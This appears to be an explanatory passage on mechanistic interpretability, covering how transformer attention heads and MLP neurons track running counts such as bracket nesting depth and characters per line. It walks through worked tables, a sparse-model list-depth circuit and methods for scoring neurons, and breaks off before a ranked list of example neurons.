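# Neurons in transformer MLP layers that track running counts and nesting depth

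## What a running quantity is and where a transformer can hold it

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Often the right next token depends on a number that has built up over everything before it, such as how many brackets are still open in a line of code. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, look for the parts of a model that hold such numbers, and single neurons are among the candidates. A short line of Python gives three examples:

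`a = [[1], [2]]`

Suppose the line follows a newline, no earlier bracket is open, and the model's tokeniser splits the line into eleven tokens (␣ stands for a space).

| Token | Nesting depth | Opening brackets so far | Characters since the last newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `␣=` | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| `␣[` | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| `[` | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| `1` | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| `]` | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| `,` | 1 | 2 | 9 |
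| `␣[` | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| `2` | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| `]` | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| `]` | 0 | 3 | 14 |

Nesting depth is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed, so it can rise and fall, while the count of opening brackets never falls. The character count grows by the length of each token. Real tokenisers often have a single token for `]]`, which lowers the depth by two, so the token's depth label depends on the character at which depth is measured. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which covers bracket depth in real Python functions, uses the token's last non-whitespace character. For character counts, the table follows *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) in including the current token.

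All three columns are running quantities: numbers fixed by the tokens up to and including the current one. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, write a plain count as

$$C(i) = \#[j \le i]\; P(j),$$

the number of positions $j$ up to $i$ at which some condition $P$ holds. If $P$ is "this token is an opening bracket", the result is the table's third column. Depth is one count minus another, openers minus closers. The same two counts settle whether a string with one type of bracket is balanced: they must be equal at the end, and closers must never have outnumbered openers on the way. Characters since the last newline need something more, a sum of token lengths that starts again at each newline:

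$$L(i) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{i} \mathrm{length}(j), \qquad m = \text{position of the last newline}.$$

The same word now contributes to the total or not, depending on whether a newline has come after it.

The distance left to a target is also a running quantity, provided that the earlier text fixes the target. This distance is useful for deciding where to break lines in fixed-width text, which Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In one prompt, the lines wrap at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. After a space, the word "tin" would end at character 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would end at 51, so a newline has to come first.

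Some of what a model might track about brackets is not a number. In `([{}])`, an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, but a depth of 2 does not determine whether the next closing bracket should be `]` or `)`. That depends on the stack top, the most recently opened bracket still unclosed. Brackets are still a popular test case, partly because there is always a definite right answer. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, chose them for a study of the open model Pythia-1B for several reasons, one being that variables such as depth have an exact value at every position.

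### The parts of a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design from which today's language models descend. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (also known as the feed-forward layer). Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this accumulating sum the name residual stream. At position $i$, after layer $\ell$, it is

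$$x_i^{(\ell)} = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{attn}_i^{(k)} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{(k)}\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every token position has its own, so the line of Python above has eleven.

Attention heads move information between positions. From each position's vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ scores how well the two match, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

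$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so information flows only forwards through the text. In the Python line, a head whose keys single out opening brackets could, at the final token, put most of its weight on the three `[` tokens, so its output would come mostly from their value vectors. The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors rather than a sum, but a model can still derive a count from it.

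The MLP does its work at one position at a time. Leaving out a constant term, its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{n} a_n(x)\, w_n^{\text{out}}, \qquad a_n(x) = \sigma\!\left(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x + b_n\right).$$

Each neuron $n$ has an input vector $w_n^{\text{in}}$, an output vector $w_n^{\text{out}}$ and a constant $b_n$. The dot product of the residual stream with the input vector measures how far the stream points along that vector. The neuron adds $b_n$ to this dot product and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, which was $\max(0,\cdot)$ in the original transformer. The result is a single number called the activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. The original model had 2,048 neurons in each layer and 512 coordinates in the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*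 (2020) popularised the names "key" and "value" for the two vectors, which are easily confused with the keys and values of attention. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) still uses this decomposition to rank individual neurons in Llama 3 models by their effect on sums and products.

Most recent models complicate the formula a little. Their neurons are gated, which means that each has two vectors on the input side. In the common variant, SwiGLU, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

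$$a_n(x) = \mathrm{Swish}\!\left(w_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot x\right)\left(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x\right), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. A gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which makes it subtract its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both $w_n^{\text{in}}$ and $w_n^{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The flip does reverse the sign of the activation. So a gated neuron whose activation falls as depth increases may do exactly the same job as one whose activation rises, and only the output vector can show whether it does.

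### Why an MLP neuron cannot accumulate anything

The neuron formula contains a single $x$, the residual stream at the current position. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as "applied to each position separately and identically". This is what makes counting difficult for a neuron, because a count depends on earlier positions and the neuron can't read them directly.

If all the attention heads were removed from the model, the residual stream at each of the three `]` tokens in the table would contain only the embedding of `]` and whatever the MLPs computed from it. The three vectors would be identical, so every neuron would have the same activation at all three tokens, even though their depths are 1, 1 and 0. Some models add a vector for the token's position to the embedding, which would let a neuron distinguish token 6 from token 11 but would give it no information about which tokens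 came in between. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one.

A neuron also does not keep its activation from one token to the next. At the first `[`, the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream at that position, and this can affect a later token only if an attention head in a later layer carries the information forward.

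If a neuron's activation follows nesting depth, attention heads in the same layer or earlier ones have therefore already produced a signal that varies with depth. The neuron converts this signal into another form, for instance by activating only when the depth exceeds 1. This conversion can be important, but a label such as "counts open brackets" attributes the attention heads' work to the neuron.

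### The recurrent ancestors

The expectation that single units might count comes from an older kind of network. Recurrent networks, the leading language models before the transformer, process text in order and compute each hidden state from the previous one, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The most successful type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, has memory cells that follow the rule

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t ,$$

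with gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ between 0 and 1 and a proposed change $g_t$ between −1 and 1. The cell's own previous value is on the right-hand side, which no MLP neuron has. Hold $f_t$ at 1, let $i_t g_t$ be close to +1 at an opening bracket, −1 at a closing bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cell contains the nesting depth. Set both gates to 0 at a newline and it starts again from zero. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) contains this construction, along with an argument that the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, cannot count without limit because its state stays between −1 and 1.

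Some trained recurrent networks contain cells that roughly track a running quantity. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks or grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened. Training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, yet one cell tracked a quotation for about 230. Some cells almost never discarded their contents, and Karpathy and colleagues called these "nearly perfect integrators". The evidence for what each cell tracked was text coloured by the cell's value, which is persuasive but doesn't establish whether the network's predictions relied on the cell.

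Later work on artificial bracket strings, where the correct count is known, partly supported the idea. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), some cells rose and fell with the brackets, while others counted the length of the input. When two bracket types were nested in each other, the LSTM seemed to use a more complicated counting scheme and failed, which is expected because the task requires knowing what is on top of the stack.

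A transformer has no loop from one token to the next. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, spell out the price: if each new state depends in an arbitrary way on the last, each has to sit in a deeper layer than the one before, and eventually the model runs out of layers. They also note that some chains of updates collapse into a single step. Counting is the friendliest case. The update $s_t = s_{t-1} + \delta(x_t)$, where $\delta$ is +1, −1 or 0 depending on the token, unrolls into

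$$s_t = s_0 + \sum_{j \le t} \delta(x_j),$$

and since the order of the terms makes no difference, attention can gather them all at once.

Some recent language models have partly brought back recurrence. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, survey hybrid models, which mix ordinary attention with layers that carry a compressed state from token to token, and find them increasingly common. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces one circuit in which that state holds the target of a lookup that ordinary attention then performs. A hybrid model could also keep a count in this kind of state, which a standard transformer lacks. The hybrid's MLP neurons still work on one position at a time.

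### What kind of unit a result is about

Papers on counting in language models report on different kinds of objects, and "neuron" sometimes covers several of them. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python with most weights forced to zero. Their introduction includes list nesting depth among the concepts that neuron activations match, but in their detailed account, an attention head writes depth to residual channel 1249, a single coordinate of the residual stream. The paper also describes two MLP neurons, which classify quotation marks and do not count. One is active on any opening quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

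A single residual channel rarely has a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, wouldn't change what the model does, so nothing in an ordinary model favors storing a quantity in a single channel. The weight-sparse models do favor this, because each part can connect to only a few channels. Rotating the MLP neurons would change the result, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately.

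In ordinary models researchers therefore often look for directions instead. A learned feature is a direction, not a neuron, found by a sparse dictionary method, an algorithm that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a very large list. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that follow the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each active over its own range; two of them covered roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The count can also be described as a subspace, a set of several directions taken together. When they averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The averages traced a twisting curve through those dimensions, which no single direction or neuron can fully describe.

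Other studies examine components larger than a single neuron. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traces wrong answers about repeated words to whole MLP blocks late in the network, without identifying which neurons in those blocks are responsible. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, find that the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct contain the distance left to a target length.

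Three methods recur, whatever the unit. One is the probe, a simple regression or classifier that researchers train to predict the quantity from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But a high score can mislead. In *Refit the Probe*, a probe for bracket depth was already right 85.9% of the time at the input layer of the small model Pythia-160M, because most tokens in real Python are at shallow depths.

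Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to find out which abilities the model loses. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the character-count subspace in an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a newline.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes to match. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a related experiment on six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The experiment shifted the subspace holding a running count instead of copying it from another run. A linear probe could recover the count in all six models, but the shift changed the answer in only three.

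## How a transformer computes a count, with list depth as the example

An attention head averages its inputs instead of adding them up, but an average is a total divided by the number of items. A head that gives every token the same weight therefore comes close to a count. Suppose a head's value is +1 at an opening bracket, −1 at a closing bracket and 0 at any other token, and its queries are all zero. Every query then scores 0 with every key, the softmax gives each of the $t$ tokens so far a weight of $1/t$, and the head outputs

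$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \le t}\delta(x_j) = \frac{d}{t},$$

where $\delta(x_j)$ is the value at token $j$ and $d$ is the nesting depth at token $t$. Depth 2 gives 0.2 at token 10 and 0.1 at token 20.

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of ways to write algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, describe this as a very common way to store a count. If a model's positional encodings (the signals that mark each token's position) are bounded, then every number inside the model is bounded however long the text becomes, so the model can't directly store a count that grows without limit. The fraction $d/t$ always stays between −1 and 1, but it is ambiguous, since an output of 0.1 could mean depth 2 at token 20 or depth 1 at token 10. To tell these apart, the model needs some information about $t$.

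### Why averaging loses the total

Without that information, attention preserves only ratios. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove this for attention that has neither positional encodings nor a causal mask, the mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. Take a text with $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones. In the first layer, every zero gets the same attention output,

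$$\frac{n_0 e^{a} v_0 + n_1 e^{b} v_1}{n_0 e^{a} + n_1 e^{b}},$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the value vectors of a zero and a one, and $a$ and $b$ are the scores that a zero's query gives to their keys. Doubling both $n_0$ and $n_1$ leaves the fraction unchanged. The zeros in "1100" therefore end up with the same vector as the zero in "10", and the same goes for the ones. The next layer starts from identical vectors and has the same problem, so extra layers don't help, and neither do MLPs.

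Language models have a causal mask, which lets them distinguish "10" from "1100", but this takes two layers. In the first layer, a head that attends evenly computes the share of ones among the tokens so far. These shares are 1 and 1/2 for "10", and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 for "1100". The share at the last token is still the same for both strings, but a second-layer head that averages the shares gets 0.75 for "10" and about 0.79 for "1100".

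A start token is a more direct solution. Many models put one special token at the beginning of every text, so its share of an even average over the first $t$ tokens is $1/t$, counting the start token as token 1. With a start token in front of "10", the share of ones at the end is 1/3 and the start token's share is also 1/3. For "1100", the shares are 2/5 and 1/5.

Barbero and colleagues doubt that models learn to use such cues well. The number of ones in a text doesn't depend on the order of its tokens, but the causal mask and positional encodings make the model's vectors depend on it. So the model has to learn from data that order is irrelevant, and the number of possible orderings grows factorially with the text's length.

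### What MLP neurons can do with the fraction

Let the head's value vector have a second coordinate, equal to 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. The head now writes both $d/t$ and $1/t$ into the residual stream. An MLP neuron with an input weight of 1 on the first and $-c$ on the second computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{d}{t}-\frac{c}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

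For $c = 1$ this gives:

| Depth $d$ | Token $t$ | Head's output $d/t$ | $1/t$ | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The activation is positive exactly when the depth exceeds 1, at any length. Its size alone does not determine the depth, since 0.10 can mean depth 2 at token 10 or depth 3 at token 20. If the neuron subtracted a constant instead of $1/t$, it could separate two depths at one position but not at another. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d/t - 0.15)$ separates depth 1 from depth 2 at token 10, but at token 20 it is zero for both.

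Several neurons together can turn the ramp into other shapes. Subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}((d-c-1)/t)$ from $\mathrm{ReLU}((d-c)/t)$ gives a step, which is 0 up to depth $c$ and $1/t$ at every greater depth. Three neurons can pick out one depth:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{d-c+1}{t}\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{d-c}{t}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{d-c-1}{t}\right)$$

is $1/t$ when the depth is $c$ and 0 at every other depth. Both constructions are adapted from the comparison functions of Yang and colleagues. The second has an awkward consequence for anyone labelling neurons. A unit's tuning curve plots its mean activation against the quantity, and here the curve of each neuron is a ramp that never comes down again. The preference for depth $c$ exists only in the sum, after the output vectors have weighted the three activations by 1, −2 and 1.

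In another construction, which checks whether a string with one type of bracket is balanced, a single neuron has a meaning of its own. Yang and colleagues have an even head compute $d/t$ and a neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d/t)$, which is positive only where closers outnumber openers. An even head in the next layer then averages this neuron's output over the whole string. In `())(`, for instance, the depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The final depth is 0, as in a balanced string, but the neuron's activation at the third token is 1/3, so the second head outputs 1/12 at the end, which shows that the string is unbalanced. In an unbalanced string of $n$ tokens, this output can be as small as $1/n^2$. It remains correct, but a fixed set of weights can't turn it into a clean yes or no at every length. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trained transformers learned to simulate this algorithm.

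A transformer can also check brackets without counting. If nesting never goes deeper than two, one layer can mark every adjacent pair of opening and closing brackets, and a later layer can ignore the marked brackets and match the rest the same way. In `(())(()())`, the first round marks three inner pairs and leaves `()()`. Each further level of depth requires another round, and the method also works with several types of bracket. A model that closes its brackets correctly may therefore have no unit that tracks depth.

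### Getting rid of the length

Dividing $d/t$ by $1/t$ would recover the depth exactly, but a layer of ReLU neurons can only compute functions made of straight pieces, and division isn't one of them. Layer normalisation can do it. This is a step, usually placed before each attention layer and each MLP, that shifts a vector to have a mean of zero and rescales it to a standard size. Since $d/t$ and $1/t$ shrink together, rescaling cancels the shrinkage:

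$$\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{d}{t},\ \frac{1}{t},\ -\frac{d}{t},\ -\frac{1}{t}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d^2+1}}\;(d,\ 1,\ -d,\ -1).$$

The negative copies make the mean zero. At depth 2, the first two numbers after normalisation are 1.26 and 0.63, whether the token is the 10th or the 20th. An ordinary transformer normalises the whole residual stream at once, so anything else in the stream affects the rescaling and the cancellation is no longer exact. Yang and colleagues avoid this by adding a linear map that selects the four numbers before normalisation, which standard models don't have.

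A shrinking signal also eventually becomes too small for computer arithmetic to represent accurately. Barbero and colleagues compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, an open model from 2024, they measured the difference between the last-layer vectors for two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other. By about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the model's number format can represent. The effect appeared later when the digits varied. The measurement covers the model's whole final vector, so it doesn't locate the loss in any particular neuron or head.

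A head can avoid much of the dilution by not attending evenly. Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, trained small transformers on strings of 512 zeros, ones and square brackets. The brackets enclosed four regions, and the task was to report the number of ones in each. The best model had a causal mask, a start token and no positional encodings, and it worked in two stages. In its first part, the encoder, every 1 attended only to the brackets before it, which marked the 1 with its region. In the second part, the decoder, a single head attended only to the ones in the region in question and to the start token. If each of these $n$ ones gets a weight proportional to $w$ and the start token gets a weight proportional to $w_0$, the ones' share of the attention is

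$$\frac{nw}{nw + w_0}.$$

With equal weights, the share is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for one, two and three ones, regardless of the text's length. The share grows more slowly as the count rises, and going from ten ones to eleven adds less than 0.01. The model's answers likewise spread over a wider range as the true count grew.

These models counted using attention. The decoder that produced the answers had no MLP, so it had no MLP neurons that could count. The first stage can also be used to restart a count, which is necessary for tracking a quantity such as characters since the last newline. An earlier head marks each token with its region, and a later head attends only to tokens with the right mark.

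The start token matters here because it appears exactly once in every text. Golkar and colleagues took three solutions that did equally well on the training task and tested them on shorter strings of 300 tokens and on strings with three regions instead of four. One solution handled both changes, another only the shorter strings, and the third only the missing region. They traced the difference to which tokens each model used as the counterweight to the ones. A high score on texts of a single length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to count in general.

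### Carrying a count forward and recomputing it

In the method described so far, the model computes each token's count directly from the earlier tokens. A model could instead update the previous token's count, as a recurrent network does. Both methods give the same answers, so researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out which one it uses.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) studies counting with a matching task. The model reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then has to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. A model that carries the count would add one at each demonstration token and subtract one at each response. A model that recomputes would go back over the whole text at every step, score +1 for each demonstration token and −1 for each response,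 as in the bracket sum, and stop when the total is zero.

The swap experiment stops the model partway through one sequence and replaces its state with the state from another. Suppose the first sequence had five demonstration tokens and the model has produced two responses, so three remain, while the replacement state comes from a sequence with one response remaining. The model should stop after one more response if the state carries the count, but should still produce three if it recomputes the count. For two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues swapped the entire residual stream at one position after the first layer. The test is needed only there, because no information moves between positions after the second layer's attention.

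All the transformers without positional encodings recomputed the count. Models with rotary encodings, a common type that encodes the distance between tokens, could partly rely on position instead, unless the training data included filler tokens that broke the link between position and count. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer without enough attention layers has to recompute. This fits the point by Mozer and colleagues that chains of updates use up layers.

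The recurrent networks in the same study did carry a count, in a subspace of their hidden state rather than in a single unit. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely. Swapping the activations of both produced the behaviour expected from the new count in only 39.9% of trials, while swapping the value along one learned direction in an LSTM of the same size did so in 82.6%. So even when a network does keep a running count, the units that correlate best with it may hold only part of it.

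If a model recomputes list depth from the brackets at every token, changing an MLP neuron that tracks depth at one token can alter the prediction there without affecting the next one. A lack of later effects therefore wouldn't show that the neuron is unimportant. Deep models can also carry some depth information forward, because heads in later layers can read what earlier layers computed at previous tokens. Experiments on two-layer models can't settle how much large models do this.

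### The list-depth circuit

Gao and colleagues found a trained model that averages and then applies a threshold. Most of their weight-sparse models, published in November 2025, have eight layers, and the sparsest keep about one weight in a thousand. The model has to finish a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The researchers first pruned the model automatically, fixing as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the model good at the task. They then simplified the result by hand and used activation patching to check their descriptions of the units.

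The circuit begins when the token embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, 759, 826 and 1711, which serve as bracket detectors. In layer 2, attention head 125 sums these channels in one coordinate of its value vector. The head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends about evenly to all tokens so far and writes the average to residual channel 1249. Gao and colleagues call the size of this channel the list depth.

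The average can take many values, but the model has to choose between two endings. Head 80 in layer 4 makes the choice with an attention sink, a slot that takes a head's attention when nothing else scores highly. In this model, the sink is a learned constant $b$ that competes with the real tokens in the softmax. If the tokens have scores $s_j$, the weight that goes to real tokens is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(S-b), \qquad S = \ln\sum_j e^{s_j}, \quad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

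Head 80 takes its query from channel 1249, so a larger average raises all the scores together. To see how sharp the switch can be, suppose that $S - b = 6d - 9$, where the 6 and the 9 are made up. The real tokens then get $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-3)$, or about 0.05, of the attention at depth 1 and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(3)$, or about 0.95, at depth 2. The sink gets the rest. The head's output is therefore close to zero for a flat list and large for a nested one. The head writes this output to residual channel 1079, which pushes the model towards the double bracket.

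In this circuit, attention writes the depth to a residual channel, and no MLP neuron stores the depth or applies the threshold. The pruned circuit did include 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, the last layer, but they act after the threshold and help convert the signal in channel 1079 into a prediction. Gao and colleagues could leave them out by rescaling that channel. Some of these neurons might well correlate with depth, because their input depends on it. Someone searching only the MLPs could then find a "depth neuron" that had no part in computing the depth.

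The short description also leaves out what attention in layer 3 writes to channel 1249. One head there does nearly the same averaging again, and another copies the result. When the researchers replaced this contribution with a linear function of what layer 2 had written, the model's prediction error rose only about a sixth as much as when they set the contribution to zero. They treat it as a redundant amplifier and drop it. The six channels that remain in the description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" in their account of this task and confident, without that qualifier, in their account of how a model closes strings. They doubt that anyone could have traced the depth circuit without examples of the task.

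"List depth" is also an imprecise name for channel 1249. The hand-built head at the start of this section had a value of −1 for closing brackets, but the circuit as described averages only opening brackets. At the end of `a = [[1], [2]]`, the depth is back to 0, but three of the eleven tokens are opening brackets, so such an average would still be well above zero. This hardly matters on the task, because a nested list usually has more opening brackets for its length than a flat one. Across Python in general, the channel would be closer to a measure of how common opening brackets have been so far.

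### Predicting the model's mistakes

A circuit description is more convincing if it predicts errors that nobody has looked for, and Gao and colleagues derived two such errors from this one. Head 125 averages over everything, so an unmatched opening bracket earlier in the file should count towards the depth of an unrelated list. When they put such a bracket in a code comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. By the same logic, an earlier list that has already ended should also interfere, since its closing bracket subtracts nothing, though their test used unmatched brackets.

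They also predicted that the average would be diluted as a list fills up with ordinary items, falling roughly as $1/t$ because the number of openers stays the same. In a long enough nested list, the average should drop to the level of a short flat list, and the model should wrongly close with a single bracket. Both the full model and the pruned one made this error, and the errors tracked the size of channel 1249.

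Both failures appear in the made-up numbers. Let $o$ be the number of opening brackets so far and set $S - b = 120\,(o/t) - 9$, which equals $6o - 9$ at token 20.

| Text | Openers | Tokens | Average | Attention to real tokens | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | `]]`, wrong |
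| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |

(The table ignores a small effect in the other direction. More tokens also means more terms in $S$, which adds about 0.7 when the length doubles and would raise the last figure to 0.09.)

The dilution problem comes from the fixed sink. The ReLU neuron described earlier compares $d/t$ with $c/t$, which shrink together, but Head 80 compares a shrinking average with a constant, so its threshold is right only over a limited range of lengths. This may have done little harm in training, since the models in the paper typically processed at most 256 tokens at a time.

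Dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose weights Gao and colleagues had not forced to zero, so the weakness isn't a side effect of sparse training. The errors are consistent with dense models averaging their brackets in a similar way, but this evidence is only behavioural. A dense model could fail on long lists for other reasons. For instance, an attention head may locate the outer bracket less reliably among more tokens. The errors alone don't show which unit in the dense model holds the depth, or whether that unit is a neuron, a channel or a direction spread over many of them.

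## Searching for neurons that follow a running quantity

Gao and colleagues traced nesting depth channel by channel in their sparse model, but nobody can do this in an ordinary dense model. There, the search usually starts by scoring every MLP neuron on how closely it follows the quantity.

### Labelling every token

The scores depend on the accuracy of the labels, which come from a short program. For Python functions, *Refit the Probe* scans the characters, adding one at `(`, `[` or `{` and subtracting one at `)`, `]` or `}`. The scan ignores quotation marks, so it also counts brackets inside strings. In `f("[", x)`, it reaches depth 2 at the quoted bracket, stays there through `x` and ends the line at 1 instead of 0. Nothing later closes the quoted bracket, so the labels in the rest of the file are one too high. Brackets in comments and regular expressions cause the same error, although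 a matched pair such as `"[]"` affects only the labels between the two brackets. *Refit the Probe* therefore calls its label a bracket count rather than a nesting depth.

A lexer, a program that splits code into strings, comments, names and operators, avoids most of these errors, and Python comes with one. Some miscounts are also easy to detect, because the depth in a complete, valid file never goes below 0 and ends at 0. A scan that breaks either rule has miscounted. For artificial bracket strings, *Refit the Probe* compared the labels with a running total at 17,844 positions and found no mismatch. Long files need to be labeled before they are split, because a piece that begins inside an open list does not begin at depth 0.

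The lexer's labels are correct for Python, but the model may track something else. The list-depth circuit that Gao and colleagues found made errors when a comment contained an unmatched bracket, so its residual channel is closer to the raw scan. However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that many code-specific MLP neurons in the Pythia models were inactive inside code comments. It makes sense to keep both sets of labels and compare each candidate neuron with them at the tokens where they differ.

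Even correctly labeled data can lack most of the depths being studied. In 2,000 chunks of Python, *Refit the Probe* found only 7 of 16 possible depth values, and a larger sample did not supply the others. A search on such data cannot find a neuron that prefers depth 12, because that depth never occurs. The uneven mix of depths also inflates scores. A probe's overall accuracy differed by up to 0.55 from its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy at each depth so that rare depths count as much as common ones. Sampling equally from each depth helps with the depths that do occur. Covering the others requires writing deeply nested code, which may differ from ordinary code in other ways too.

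### From activations to a ranked list

The next step is to run the model on the labelled text and record each neuron's activation at each token. If $q(t)$ is the label of token $t$ and $N_v$ tokens have the value $v$, the tuning curve of neuron $n$ is

$$m_n(v) = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{t:\,q(t)=v} a_n(t).$$

A neuron that follows the quantity has a curve that varies a lot from value to value. Ranking by that variance alone would favor neurons whose activations are simply large, so a fairer score divides it by the neuron's total variance:

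$$\text{score}_n = \frac{\sum_v N_v\,\big(m_n(v)-\bar a_n\big)^2}{\sum_t \big(a_n(t)-\bar a_n\big)^2},$$

where $\bar a_n$ is the neuron's mean over all tokens. The score is 1 if the label fixes the activation completely. The F-statistic, one of the ranking methods that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tried, compares the variance between groups with the variance within them, and on a given set of labelled tokens it puts the neurons in the same order.

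Here is the Python line from the start, `a = [[1], [2]]`, with its depth labels and the activations of four made-up neurons:

| Token | Depth | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `␣=` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `␣[` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `[` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| `1` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `]` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| `,` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| `␣[` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
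| `2` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `]` | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `]` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging within each depth and applying the formula gives the ranked list:

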